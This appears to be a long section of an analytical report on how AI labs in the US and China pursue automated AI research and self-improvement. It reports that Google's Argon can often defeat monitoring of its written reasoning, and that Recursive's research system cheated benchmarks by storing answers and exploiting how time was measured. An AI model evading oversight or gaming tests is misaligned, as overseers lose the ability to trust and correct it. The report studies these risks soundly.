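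Gemini also generates some of its own training data and explores possible solutions, looking for strategies that don't appear in anything people have written. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs Google DeepMind, says the company won't abandon human data, because it keeps the models useful and helps them understand how people want to work.

### Google's thresholds for automated research

Google's Frontier Safety Framework sets Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), the points at which a model could pose a serious risk without extra safeguards. Two concern machine-learning R&D. In the September 2025 version, a model reaches the acceleration level if its use has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates. It reaches the automation level if it can fully automate the work of any team of Google researchers focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost.

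Google said in its November 2025 safety report on Gemini 3 Pro that the two capabilities would probably appear together, but that either could raise the risks without the other. METR's findings at Anthropic illustrate how one could appear alone, since progress there seems to have doubled while people still direct the work. AI might also replace a research team without speeding anything up, if the team had spent most of its time waiting for chips. One danger Google has in mind is progress too fast for human oversight and governance to keep up. It describes its threat models in this area as abstract, uncertain and novel.

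Anthropic's threshold for acceleration is a doubling of the pace. Google's wording has no number, which leaves it more room for judgement, and it isn't clear whether a doubling would count as "substantially" faster. Google's automation level is stricter about cost because it requires rough parity, while Anthropic's applies to models that could replace its research staff at up to five times the cost.

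Google says Argon is a significant step up in capability, but its summary doesn't list either R&D level among the thresholds it can't rule out Argon reaching. The thresholds it does list, quoted in thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, concern help with cyberattacks, dangerous biological information, and stealth and situational awareness. The finding of no significant end-to-end acceleration also puts Argon below the acceleration level.

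The stealth threshold, which covers models that might undermine or evade human oversight, is also relevant here because Google's agents now run experiments on their own. Google monitors its agents' actions and written reasoning, and has a team to respond to alerts. It avoids training models directly against these monitors, since that could teach them to hide their reasoning. According to thezvi, Argon can often defeat the monitoring of its written reasoning when it has a motive to, but doing so makes it worse at hard tasks. This drop in performance offers some protection for difficult research and much less for routine work, such as editing a test script.

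### What Google's leaders say

Kavukcuoglu, who succeeded the co-founder Demis Hassabis as head of Google DeepMind in August 2026, has made stronger statements than those in the safety report. In November he told the Financial Times that recursive self-improvement was behind the recent leap in Gemini's capabilities (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). He also said Google would keep human oversight because of the danger of losing control.

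This is hard to reconcile with a report, only weeks older, that found no significant end-to-end acceleration. Timing may be part of the explanation, since Google released three more Gemini 4 models, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon, in October and November, and Argon could have helped with those. Kavukcuoglu also seems to use RSI in the loose sense, in which any help from AI counts. Google may also have the same conflicting incentives as Anthropic, to sound cautious in a safety report and ambitious to investors. Alphabet had recently lost half a trillion dollars of market value in one day over its AI spending plans, according to Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad*.

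Kavukcuoglu gave the newspaper no details of how Google applies self-improvement. He attributed much of the progress to investments and bets Google DeepMind had made six or seven months earlier, and said there had been no big sudden change. His account is more consistent with the safety report than the headline claim is.

In September, Logan Kilpatrick of Google DeepMind cited Gemini versions released a few weeks apart as a sign that improvement was speeding up. The four Gemini 4 models came out within seven weeks. However, release dates are poor evidence of faster improvement, because the four models belong to one family and serve different needs, such as speed or advanced research, so they may share much of the same underlying work.

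Google co-founder Sergey Brin had called recursive self-improvement (RSI) critical to Argon's development. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was more cautious in Kantrowitz's October 2026 interview *Sundar Pichai*. He agreed that RSI contributed, but said Google was "pretty far from the end state of RSI". He described loops in which agents help researchers with various parts of model development, and expected further progress in 2027. He also said Google's developers had noticed a steep change once they had Argon, because it solved problems that earlier models couldn't.

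None of these statements includes a date for automating research. The closest to a long-term plan is in Patel's 2025 interview with two of Gemini's leaders, *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer*. Patel sums up part of Shazeer's outlook as wanting a million automated researchers running in Google's data centres, an aspiration with no schedule or definition.

Google's leaders talk more readily about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at all kinds of intellectual work. In January 2026, Hassabis thought AGI probably needed one or two more big breakthroughs, in areas such as continual learning, memory and long-term planning (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*). This forecast is about general AI, so it is weak evidence of when Google will automate its research. A system that can't learn continually could still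 automate most of a lab's experiments, and it might then help to find the missing breakthroughs.

### How Google's disclosures compare

OpenAI has published two sets of measurements since September 2026, some with trends going back to January, and aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. Anthropic's index compares August with February, and the Associated Press reported that the company encouraged its competitors to share similar metrics. Google has set no target date and has not begun publishing such measurements regularly. It published its figures on code in a safety report for one model, so outsiders may have to wait for another such report to learn whether the 11.9% figure is rising.

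Google has also published nothing like METR's assessment of Anthropic, so for now the finding that AI has not significantly accelerated Google's research is the company's own. The Argon report has separate sections on independent testing for chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity and manipulation, but none for machine-learning R&D. Pichai told Kantrowitz that independent evaluators, like the auditors who check a company's accounts, are a natural next step for the industry.

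## Meta, SpaceXAI, Microsoft and the start-ups founded to automate AI research

About a year before OpenAI and Anthropic published their measurements, Meta claimed that its AI was improving itself. In *Personal Superintelligence*, an open letter of July 30, 2025, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg wrote that the company had begun to see "glimpses" of such self-improvement in the previous few months. He called the improvement "slow for now, but undeniable".

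Zuckerberg gave an example the same day on Meta's *Second Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025). Meta teams had used Llama 4, the company's language model at the time, to build agents that help improve the Facebook algorithm. He said this was happening "in low volume" and that he wasn't sure it had contributed much to the quarter's earnings.

The Facebook algorithm decides which posts people see. Improving it brings in more advertising money but doesn't make Llama better at building agents, so the example is one AI system improving a different one. Noor Al-Sibai, writing for the technology site Futurism, asked for extraordinary evidence and thought the claim might be a fib, a very generous reading of events or a sign of real change. Zuckerberg gave investors no figure for the speed of the improvement, but he said Meta wants self-improving AI because a system meant to become smarter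 than people can't learn only from them and needs a way to improve itself.

### Meta's research agents

Meta's engineers have since published details of two agents. *Ranking Engineer Agent (REA)* (2026) describes an agent that works on Meta's ad-ranking models. It comes up with a hypothesis, launches a training job to test it, fixes whatever breaks and uses the result to plan the next experiment. Some of this work takes weeks, so the agent shuts down while it waits for a job and resumes when there is more to do. People make the key strategic decisions.

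Meta reports that in its first production use, the agent doubled average model accuracy over a baseline across six models and raised engineering output fivefold. The accuracy figure is hard to interpret, because a model that is right 60% of the time can't become twice as accurate. Meta presumably means that the agent's improvement was twice as large as the baseline's. The output figure comes from a small sample of three engineers.

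Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2026) introduces the other agent, which writes kernels for Nvidia and AMD chips, ordinary processors and MTIA, Meta's own line of AI chips. It does much the same job as Google's AlphaEvolve. The ads agent uses it, but Meta says it works for other AI models too. It is therefore more likely than the ads agent to create real feedback, because faster kernels could shorten the training of the language models behind the agents.

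A year after Zuckerberg's letter, Meta's investors heard little more about self-improvement. On the *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), finance chief Susan Li said the company had launched more changes from its "ranking agents" in the first half of the year, but didn't say how many. She also listed payments for other companies' AI tokens among the main reasons Meta's costs had grown. If Meta's engineers use those tokens for coding, some of the uplift at Meta comes from its competitors' models.

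Meta's language models also don't look like the product of a fast feedback loop. In March 2026, Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* relayed reports that Meta had postponed its next model until at least May after disappointing internal tests. The model was doing worse than Gemini 3, which Google had released in November, and executives had discussed temporarily leasing Gemini for Meta's own products. Meta has since released its Muse Spark models. Zuckerberg said in July that they were impressive for their size and that larger ones were coming.

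Meta's safety framework, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, defines catastrophic outcomes in three areas: cybersecurity, chemical and biological risks, and loss of control. Meta added loss of control recently, according to its *Scaling How We Build and Test Advanced AI*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have thresholds for automated research, but Meta doesn't treat it as a separate area. A research agent that escaped supervision would clearly count as loss of control, but it is less clear where Meta would put a model that doubled the pace of the company's research while people watched every step. In its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, Meta judged the remaining risks in all three areas acceptable for using the model in its AI assistant.

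Zuckerberg's more recent writing plays down automation. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, he wrote, "Invention, not automation, will be the greatest contribution of superintelligence." This claim can't be checked without a definition of "invention".

### Macrohard and Microsoft

Elon Musk's AI company, SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, has a project to run a software company with AI agents. Musk named it Macrohard, as a joke about Microsoft. Writing, testing and running programs make up a large part of an AI lab's work, so agents that could do this for a whole company would also be useful in a lab. The project would not necessarily automate AI research, however, since the agents could be producing unrelated products such as accounting software.

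In March 2026 Macrohard had stalled after changes in leadership, according to Transformer. Only two of xAI's eleven co-founders were left, and Musk said that the company "was not built right first time around" and was being rebuilt. He responded to the reports about Macrohard by saying that it was a joint project of xAI and Tesla, also called Digital Optimus. That clarifies who owns the project, but there is still no public measurement of what its agents can do. A useful disclosure would be a product that the agents had built and maintained, with a count of how often people had to intervene.

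In April 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, estimated that AI had written 20% to 30% of the code in the company's repositories. Microsoft researchers have also released R&D-Agent, an open-source system for machine-learning competitions in which one agent proposes ideas and another writes the code. Neither the estimate nor the system shows how much AI contributes to developing Microsoft's own models. The estimate covers the whole company, which mostly makes other software, and R&D-Agent works on competition problems that come with a scoring rule written by someone else.

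### Sakana AI and the AI Scientist

The start-ups have published less about their internal operations but more about their methods. Sakana AI, a Tokyo company founded in 2023 by David Ha, Llion Jones and Ren Ito, opened a research group for self-improving AI, the RSI Lab, in June 2026. *RSI Is the New AGI* lists Sakana among the organisations that took advantage of the sudden interest in RSI after Anthropic's essay that month, but the company had already been working on automated research for some time.

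Sakana's AI Scientist carries out a small research project from start to finish. It generates an idea, writes the code, runs the experiments, analyses the data, writes the paper and then reviews it. One of the three papers Sakana submitted to a workshop at a major machine-learning conference passed the first round of peer review. This was a real achievement for a system that handles the whole process, but the workshop accepted 70% of submissions, so about two out of three average papers would have been accepted.

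### How the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites itself

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a program developed at Sakana AI and the University of British Columbia that works on its own code, whereas the AI Scientist does research on other programs. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice. Nobody can prove, for example, that a new search tool will help a coding agent. The Darwin version instead makes the change and then tests it.

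The system starts with one simple coding agent, made up of a language model and some Python code that lets the model run commands and edit files. The system picks an agent to be the parent. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at a programming benchmark, proposes a feature that might have helped, and adds it to its own code to produce a child. The child then takes the benchmark too. If it still works and can still edit code, it joins an archive from which the system picks later parents.

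The choice of parent favours agents that score well and have few working children. A simplified version of the rule is

weight = score / (1 + number of children)

An agent that scores 40% and has four children gets a weight of 0.08, while one that scores 30% and has one child gets 0.15. The system is almost twice as likely to choose the weaker agent, because it has explored fewer changes to that agent. Like AlphaEvolve's varied population, this helps keep the search from getting stuck. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored below their own parents.

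To save money, the system tests most agents on only a few tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects, each child agent first gets 10 tasks and then, if it can do the basics, another 50. Only child agents that solve more than 40% of those 60 and rank in the archive's top two go on to 200.

After 80 rounds, the agent's score on SWE-bench rose from 20% to 50%. Its score on Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages, rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Most of the changes were sensible engineering. The agent learned to view part of a file instead of all of it and to replace a single piece of text without rewriting the rest. It also began making several attempts at a problem and having a language model pick the best.

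The underlying language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote all of the changes. The run improved the code around the model but did not alter the model's weights. Zhang and colleagues also tried the finished agents with other models and on the benchmark the agents hadn't evolved on.

| Test | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the run) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
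| SWE-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot, agent evolved on Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot, agent evolved on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, agent evolved on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The most striking result is in the second row, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than its predecessor with the simple starting code but far better with the evolved code, so the run's improvements were not just tricks that suited one model. The result in the last row is much weaker, with nine more tasks solved out of 200, which could be partly luck.

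Picking the best of 80 agents also inflates the result, since the winner was probably lucky as well as good. The Polyglot scores give an idea of how much: they rose 24 points, from 14% to 38%, on the 50 tasks used during the search, but 16.5 points on the full benchmark. The 30-point gain on SWE-bench was also measured on a subset of the benchmark, so it may be somewhat inflated too.

Zhang and colleagues argue that an agent that gets better at solving coding benchmarks also gets better at improving itself, because editing its own code is a coding task. They tested this with a version in which the original agent made all the changes. It improved early on and then levelled off, whereas the full system kept improving. A version with no archive, which always built on its latest self, also did worse than the full system. This is decent evidence that self-modification helped, though only over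 80 rounds on two benchmarks.

The loop is also less complete than the name suggests. People wrote the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive, and the agent can't change them. A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks, and the result fell short of the best closed-source agents of the time. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed language model limits the system's progress. They suggest that a later version could rewrite its own training script and so update the model. That would bring the system much closer to RSI in the strict sense, but it would also be far more expensive, because testing each change would mean training a model.

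Later systems have loosened some of the other restrictions. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by measuring how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is, so an agent that does poorly on the benchmark can still be worth developing if its descendants are excellent. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a system called Hyperagents can edit the procedure it uses to make its changes.

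### Recursive Superintelligence

Recursive Superintelligence, usually called Recursive, is trying something similar on the code that trains AI models. GV, one of its investors, says in a statement titled *Recursive Superintelligence* that some of the company's staff co-wrote the Darwin Gödel Machine paper. Richard Socher, who founded the chatbot company You.com, is chief executive. His co-founders include Yuandong Tian, a former research director at Meta, and Tim Rocktäschel, who led work on self-improvement at Google DeepMind. NDTV also names Peter Norvig, a well-known AI researcher, and Tim Shi, co-founder of the software company Cresta, as part of the team.

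Recursive Superintelligence came out of secrecy in May 2026 with $650 million. It plans to build AI that improves AI and then extend the approach to other sciences, according to The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*. In a July talk, *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*, Socher (2026) described the long-term goal, which has no date, as a "Eureka machine" that would eventually make nearly all of humanity's inventions. daily.dev's *Recursive Superintelligence raises $650M at $4.65bn valuation to build self-improving AI* reported that the nearer target was a "Level 1" autonomous training system by mid-2026.

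Recursive published its first results on June 11 in *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026). Its system proposes an idea, implements it, runs the experiment, checks the result and decides what to try next, and it pursues many such lines of research at once. The system set records on three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Task | Previous best | Recursive |
|---|---|---|---|
| NanoChat Autoresearch | Lowest loss after five minutes of training on one GPU | 0.9372 | 0.9109 |
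| NanoGPT Speedrun | Shortest time to train a small model to a set loss | 79.7 seconds | 77.5 seconds |
| SOL-ExecBench | Kernel speed, where 1.0 is the estimated limit of the hardware | 0.699 | 0.754 |

Loss in the first row is in bits per byte of text. The previous best came from a public project in which dozens of people and hundreds of their agents worked on the same problem. Recursive's solution trained to the same quality about 1.3 times faster. The company also started its system from a deliberately basic program, and the system still finished slightly ahead of the public project, at 0.9344. Recursive points out that the language models it uses may already have known many of the published techniques, so the result doesn't prove that the system rediscovered them.

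The speedrun record is 2.2 seconds, or about 3%, faster than the old one. The kernel result closed 18% of the remaining gap to the hardware's limit:

1 − (1 − 0.754) / (1 − 0.699) ≈ 0.18

It may be the most useful of the three results, because large models also run on kernels, while the other two results come from small models.

BestHub's *Recursive AI's First Results* reports attempts to cheat on all three benchmarks. Some kernels looked fast because they had stored the answers from an earlier run or exploited the way the test measured time. Recursive responded with stricter automatic checks and human feedback.

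Existing language models still run the search, and the small models that the system trains don't take over the research. Like the Darwin Gödel Machine, Recursive's system has improved something useful to AI research but has not yet produced its own successor.

### What investors are paying for

Investors valued Recursive at $4.65 billion when it was four months old and had fewer than 30 employees and no product, according to The Next Web's *A four-month-old startup just raised $650 million to build AI* (2026). It had also published no results. Two other start-ups, Mirendil and Inherent Labs, also say they aim to build self-improving AI. The technology analyst Michael Spencer, quoted in *RSI Is the New AGI*, observed that the latest very large first funding rounds had gone to companies pursuing this idea.

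The money is evidence that investors take automated AI research seriously. It is much weaker evidence that they expect it to work. Suppose they thought Recursive had a 5% chance of becoming worth $93 billion and would otherwise be worth nothing:

0.05 × $93 billion = $4.65 billion

On those numbers, the price is fair even though the company will probably fail. Some backers also have other reasons to invest. Nvidia and AMD make the chips such a company needs, so they gain if it buys a lot of them, whether or not its research succeeds.

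Recursive will spend much of the money on computing. In July, Amazon's *Recursive Signs $410 Million Multi-Year Collaboration with AWS to Scale Self-Improving AI* (2026) announced that the company would run its research system on Amazon's cloud. The agreement is worth 63% of what Recursive had raised two months earlier. In the announcement, Socher said that the system had already outperformed "years of human optimization". It did so on the speedrun leaderboard, by 2.2 seconds. The larger budget will let Recursive try its methods on bigger models, where a gain of the same size would be worth much more.

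## China: company projects and state plans

In September 2025, Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company Alibaba, presented a three-stage roadmap to artificial superintelligence, or AI that surpasses people. KrASIA covered the speech in *Alibaba Cloud lays out vision for artificial superintelligence at Apsara Conference 2025* (2025). The third stage is "self-iteration", by which Wu mainly meant AI learning from raw data about the physical world. *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou* (2025), by an audience member, calls the speech the first serious promotion of superintelligence by a major Chinese technology company, and a departure from the industry's cautious way of talking.

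A year later, Wu's plan was much closer to RSI as American labs use the term. 李 (2026), in *为了1000倍于人类的机器思考，阿里准备做这三件事*, reports that Wu named RSI as the path to superintelligence. A model would find its own weaknesses from real feedback, design experiments, build training data and evaluate the results, then repeat the process. Alibaba also announced that it had tried this.

### Alibaba's month of automated runs

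Alibaba (2026) said in a press release that its flagship language model, Qwen3.8-Max, completed 33 improvement cycles during a month of fully automated runs. IT168's *阿里公布全模态模型新进展，Qwen4和下代视频模型均在训练中* (2026) contrasts this with the usual process, in which researchers find a fault through tests or user feedback, prepare data, train the model once and release it, then analyse faults again for the next version. In Alibaba's experiment, the model set up the training process, made the data, designed the experiments and located the faults.

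The extent of human involvement is unclear. IT之家's *阿里 Qwen4 和下代视频模型训练中，Qwen4.5 后模型将扩展至 5-10T 参数* (2026), reporting from the conference, repeats the company's claim of "zero participation" by humans. Khaleej Times' *Alibaba deepens AI push with new chip, bigger model; shares jump 5%* (2026), however, reports that Wu credited the Qwen team with progress in getting models to improve themselves with "limited" human involvement. Both accounts could be accurate if nobody intervened during the month but people had chosen the goal, supplied the chips and decided afterwards what to release.

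Thirty-three cycles in a little over a month is about one a day. Nobody pretrains a model the size of Qwen3.8-Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters, in a day, so the cycles were almost certainly rounds of further training on the existing model or tests on smaller ones.

The updated model's score on an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis rose from 40 to 45. An outside firm's index is better evidence than an internal test, but IT168 attributes the gain to self-improvement together with post-training and other techniques. Alibaba hasn't said how much each contributed, so it is unclear how important the month's automated cycles were.

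*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) helps in judging such claims by distinguishing claims about the product (the final system is better) from claims about the process (for example, the system has become better at making improvements). It reviews 90 papers that describe their own systems as RSI. Only 22% checked the results of at least two reruns of the whole loop, so in most cases a lucky run could explain the gain. Of the 26 that claimed a better improvement procedure, four compared earlier and later procedures from the same starting point and with the same budget.

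Alibaba's score is evidence of how good the new Qwen3.8-Max is, but not of whether it is better than the old version at improving models. To test that, Alibaba could give both versions identical copies of a third model and the same number of chips, let each work on its copy for a month, and compare the results. If the new version repeatedly produced the better model, Alibaba would have evidence of recursion.

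Alibaba also reported two engineering results. In the first, Qwen3.8-Max adapted the software that runs a new, smaller Qwen model to an unfamiliar chip from Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head. Throughput rose by 96%, so the same chips could serve almost twice as much text. In the second, the model spent more than 60 hours designing a bus module, the part of a chip that moves data between components. It called chip-design software more than 10,000 times and reduced the module's area by 42%. As with Google's AlphaEvolve, a computer could measure success in both tasks, and the results could lower the cost of later AI research.

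### How MiniMax's model rewrote its own tools

MiniMax, an AI company listed in Hong Kong, had described a similar loop six months earlier and in more detail. It released its M2.7 model on March 18, 2026, and called it the company's first model to be deeply involved in its own development, according to CnTechPost's *MiniMax releases next-gen AI model M2.7 with self-evolution capabilities* (2026).

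MiniMax gives its reinforcement-learning team's daily work as an example. A researcher discusses an idea with an agent, which reviews the literature, prepares the data and launches the experiment. The agent then monitors the run, reads the logs, fixes bugs and analyses the scores. People step in for critical decisions. MiniMax says M2.7 can handle 30% to 50% of this workflow but doesn't define the percentage, which could be a share of the steps or of the hours people used to spend. A model that did half the steps might save much less than half the time if those steps were the quick ones.

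MiniMax also let M2.7 work alone on a narrower problem, improving a model's performance at programming. M2.7 could change the scaffold, the code around a model that gives it tools and instructions, as well as the settings that control how the model picks its words. It went through the following loop more than 100 times:

1. Read the records of failed attempts and work out what went wrong.
2. Plan a change and edit the scaffold's code.
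3. Run the evaluation again and compare the scores.
4. Keep the change or undo it.

One of the settings was temperature, which controls how much a model favours its most likely next token. If the model gives token *i* a score *s*ᵢ, then at temperature *T* it picks that token with probability

e^(*s*ᵢ/*T*) / Σ e^(*s*ⱼ/*T*)

where the sum runs over all the candidates. With two candidates that score 2 and 1, a temperature of 1 gives them probabilities of 73% and 27%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes these to 88% and 12%, so the model takes fewer chances. M2.7 searched for the best combination of temperature and two penalties that discourage repetition. It also wrote more specific working instructions and added a check for agents stuck in a loop. One instruction, for example, told the model to look for the same bug in other files after fixing it in one.

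These improvements are sensible and similar to those of the Darwin Gödel Machine. Like that system, M2.7 did not change the model's weights. MiniMax reports a 30% gain on its internal tests, which could be relative (from 40% to 52%, for example) or in percentage points (from 40% to 70%).

The loop's own tests probably flatter it as well. Suppose the evaluation had 200 tasks, the model solved half of them, and its success on each was down to chance. The score would then vary from run to run with a standard error of

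√(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) ≈ 3.5 percentage points

If 100 changes had no effect, the best of them would still look about 2.5 standard errors better on average, or nearly 9 points. Testing the final scaffold once on fresh tasks would remove this bias. Chen and colleagues found that 60% of the RSI papers evaluated their systems on tasks that were not used to choose the changes.

MiniMax's other experiment used a public benchmark, which makes the results easier to compare with those of foreign models. M2.7 entered 22 machine-learning competitions, each small enough to run on one modest GPU, and had 24 hours to keep improving its entries. After each round, it wrote notes for itself and criticised its own results. Across three runs of the experiment, M2.7 won medals in an average of 66.6% of the competitions, compared with 75.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 71.2% for GPT-5.4. The gap between M2.7 and Opus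 was about two competitions.

MiniMax expects self-improvement to move gradually towards full autonomy, with AI coordinating data, training and evaluation without people. It gives no date.

### Z.ai, DeepSeek, Moonshot and ByteDance

Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, has committed money to automating AI research but published little about its results. In September 2026 it raised about $5 billion, and it plans to spend some 60% of the net proceeds on its next models, a "Fully Self Training system" and the computing to support them, according to Global Times' *Z.AI raises $5 billion via share sale, bond issuance*. The company didn't give a separate budget for the self-training system within that total of roughly $3 billion.

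The Standard's *Zhipu AI pivots to AGI with Touch High Plan* describes Z.ai's system as a standard way for AIs to create new knowledge by playing against one another. Self-play worked very well for Go, where the rules determine the winner. In AI research, somebody has to decide what counts as winning, and Z.ai hasn't explained how its system would make that decision.

DeepSeek's plans are known mainly from a leaked record of a four-hour investor meeting with its founder, Liang Wenfeng, in May 2026. The record has circulated since July. *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that National Business Daily obtained a record of the meeting and had an institutional investor in DeepSeek verify it. DeepSeek hasn't confirmed it.

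In that record, Liang says that DeepSeek's long-term goal is AGI and lists the steps in order. Models must first learn continually, as people do, instead of needing the full background to every task. They could then take over more human work and help develop better AI, and only after that would AI move into robots, according to 信報's *DeepSeek丨梁文鋒:公司長期目標是做AGI 不追求利潤最大化*. In ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, Liang admits that the team doesn't yet know how to achieve continual learning. DeepSeek's plan puts that step before automated research, while Alibaba and MiniMax are trying to automate research with the models they already have.

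Moonshot AI is best known for Kimi K3, a strong model released in July 2026. The company has not published a comparable measure of how much of its research AI does.

Researchers at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, published "The Last AI Built by Humans" in September 2026 with others from Tsinghua University and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. The paper sets out a five-stage roadmap, according to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*. At first, an AI carries out improvement procedures that engineers designed. It then chooses how to upgrade itself, and in later stages it decides what information or experience it needs and adapts after release. In the last stage, it keeps refining the methods for improving AI.

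MiniMax's experiment probably belongs at the second stage, because people built the loop and M2.7 chose the changes. The paper predicts that software engineering will advance through the stages more easily than robotics or scientific discovery, but gives no timetable. It is a framework proposed by researchers, so it is weak evidence of what ByteDance itself is building.

### Research agents at laboratories and universities

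*ZGCM-1* (2026), which covers a much smaller project, gives the most informative Chinese account of AI's role in building a model. The project produced a 7-billion-parameter language model at Zhongguancun Academy and a sister institute in Beijing. Agents launched experiments on the cluster, read the logs, diagnosed failures and changed settings. In one case they measured how data moved through the storage system and adjusted the training software, which sped up training substantially. Another agent listened to meetings and passed the resulting tasks to other agents.

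Nine core members of the team each rated 11 kinds of task on a scale from L1, where AI helps with single steps, to L5, where AI also chooses the research objectives. The team then agreed on a level for each kind.

| Task | Agreed level | Division of work |
|---|---|---|
| Experimentation and monitoring; deployment | L4 | AI plans and carries out the work within goals that people set |
| Seven other kinds of task | L3 | AI manages routine work, and people approve consequential decisions |
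| Design of the model's architecture; design of learning algorithms | L2 | AI follows procedures that people specify |

Only one of the 99 ratings was L5. The ratings are opinions from people who built the system, but publishing all of them lets outsiders see how much the nine raters disagreed. As at OpenAI, agents do best at monitoring, and people still supply most of the central ideas.

The project also shows why this unevenness matters for the pace of progress. The team estimates that its methods cut the time needed to train the model to a given quality by a factor of 4.2, compared with a standard approach:

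1.4 × 1.5 × 1.8 × 1.1 ≈ 4.2

The factor of 1.5 came from faster, less precise arithmetic. The other three factors came from the model's architecture and its learning algorithm, and together account for a factor of about 2.8. So most of the gain came from the two areas in which the team gave AI the least autonomy. In this project, people found or chose most of the methods that made training more efficient, though agents that run experiments well save researchers a lot of time.

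ASI-Evolve, a system from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, proposes changes to a model's architecture, data or learning algorithm, tests them and uses the results to plan the next round. New Atlas' *Self-improving AI model has people talking* reports that its changes to one component raised a benchmark score by 0.97 points, compared with 0.34 for a human design. Xu Weixian, one of its developers, said that people always propose the purpose of an experiment and the core ideas, and that the system searches quickly in the direction they set.

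Shanghai Jiao Tong and Tsinghua are public universities, and the Shanghai laboratory has state backing. Public money therefore supports research on self-improving AI in China, as it does in many countries. That funding alone does not show that the state has made such AI a goal.

### What the state's plans ask for

The State Council, China's cabinet, published its "AI Plus" plan in August 2025. The plan's main numerical targets are for the adoption of new kinds of intelligent devices and AI agents, which are meant to exceed 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

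Science and technology come first among the plan's six areas, ahead of industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The plan calls for scientific AI models and AI tools for research and development, and mentions fields such as biomanufacturing, quantum technology and 6G. Almost all of this is AI for science. The plan also supports basic research on AI models and more efficient ways to train them, but it doesn't propose having AI do that research.

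In October 2025, the Communist Party's Central Committee issued recommendations setting the direction of the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. They call for carrying out AI Plus in full, using AI to change how scientific research is done, and taking a leading position in AI's industrial applications. Using AI to find new battery materials, for example, would serve all three aims without advancing recursive self-improvement (RSI).

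Neither the AI Plus plan nor the recommendations names AGI or self-improving AI as a national goal. The best-known official endorsement of general AI came earlier, in April 2023, when the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The phrase can mean AGI or simply "general-purpose AI", such as a chatbot that handles many tasks. A month later, Beijing's city government used the same phrase in measures that mostly supported large language models.

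### Is the Chinese state pursuing general AI?

China analysts disagree about how to interpret this record. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of CSET have argued that the state is backing several routes to AGI, including systems modelled on the brain and robots that learn from the physical world. The state has supported the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence since 2020, and the institute's name and research programme leave little doubt that it is pursuing AGI. Their case therefore doesn't depend on one ambiguous phrase from the Politburo. Analysts who look only for an American-style race to build larger language models could miss such work.

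In March 2026, Luo Fuli, who leads AI model development at the phone maker Xiaomi, told the state-backed Zhongguancun Forum that "self-evolution", or self-improving AI, would be the biggest trend in AI over the next year. Chow (2026), in *China races against US for AI's holy grail*, reports Luo's view that a workable path to self-evolution had begun to appear. Major policymakers were in the audience, and officials let companies pursue self-improving AI openly.

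Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argued in 2025 that there was little evidence of a Chinese race to superintelligence. The adoption targets in AI Plus are the best evidence for his view. If China's government expected superintelligence within a few years and believed that the first country to build it would dominate, it would have little reason to measure success mainly by the spread of ordinary devices and agents. It would be more likely to concentrate chips and researchers in one or two laboratories.

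The known distribution of chips doesn't suggest a state drive for AGI. In the leaked minutes, Liang says that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, allocated 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips to DeepSeek and sold more to bigger internet companies, which ChinaTalk takes to be ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. DeepSeek may be the Chinese company most single-mindedly devoted to AGI, so a state pursuing AGI would presumably have directed more chips to it.

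The public evidence fits a state policy of spreading AI through the economy, alongside companies that pursue AGI for their own reasons. The same data centres, power plants and domestic chips serve both aims, so the government could shift to pursuing AGI faster than a country that had to build them first. Military or classified projects would leave few traces in public plans, so public sources can't establish whether Beijing has such a programme.

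### How far behind are Chinese models?

Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, said American companies still appeared "several months ahead" in September 2026, in a South China Morning Post article republished by CNA. A claim by the Chinese company Z.ai suggests a smaller gap. Xu reports in *China's Z.AI Unveils GLM-5.3, Says It Leads Open-Source AI Models* that when Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, it claimed the model's coding and agent abilities approached those of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5 in June, so by its own account Z.ai was roughly two months behind on those skills.

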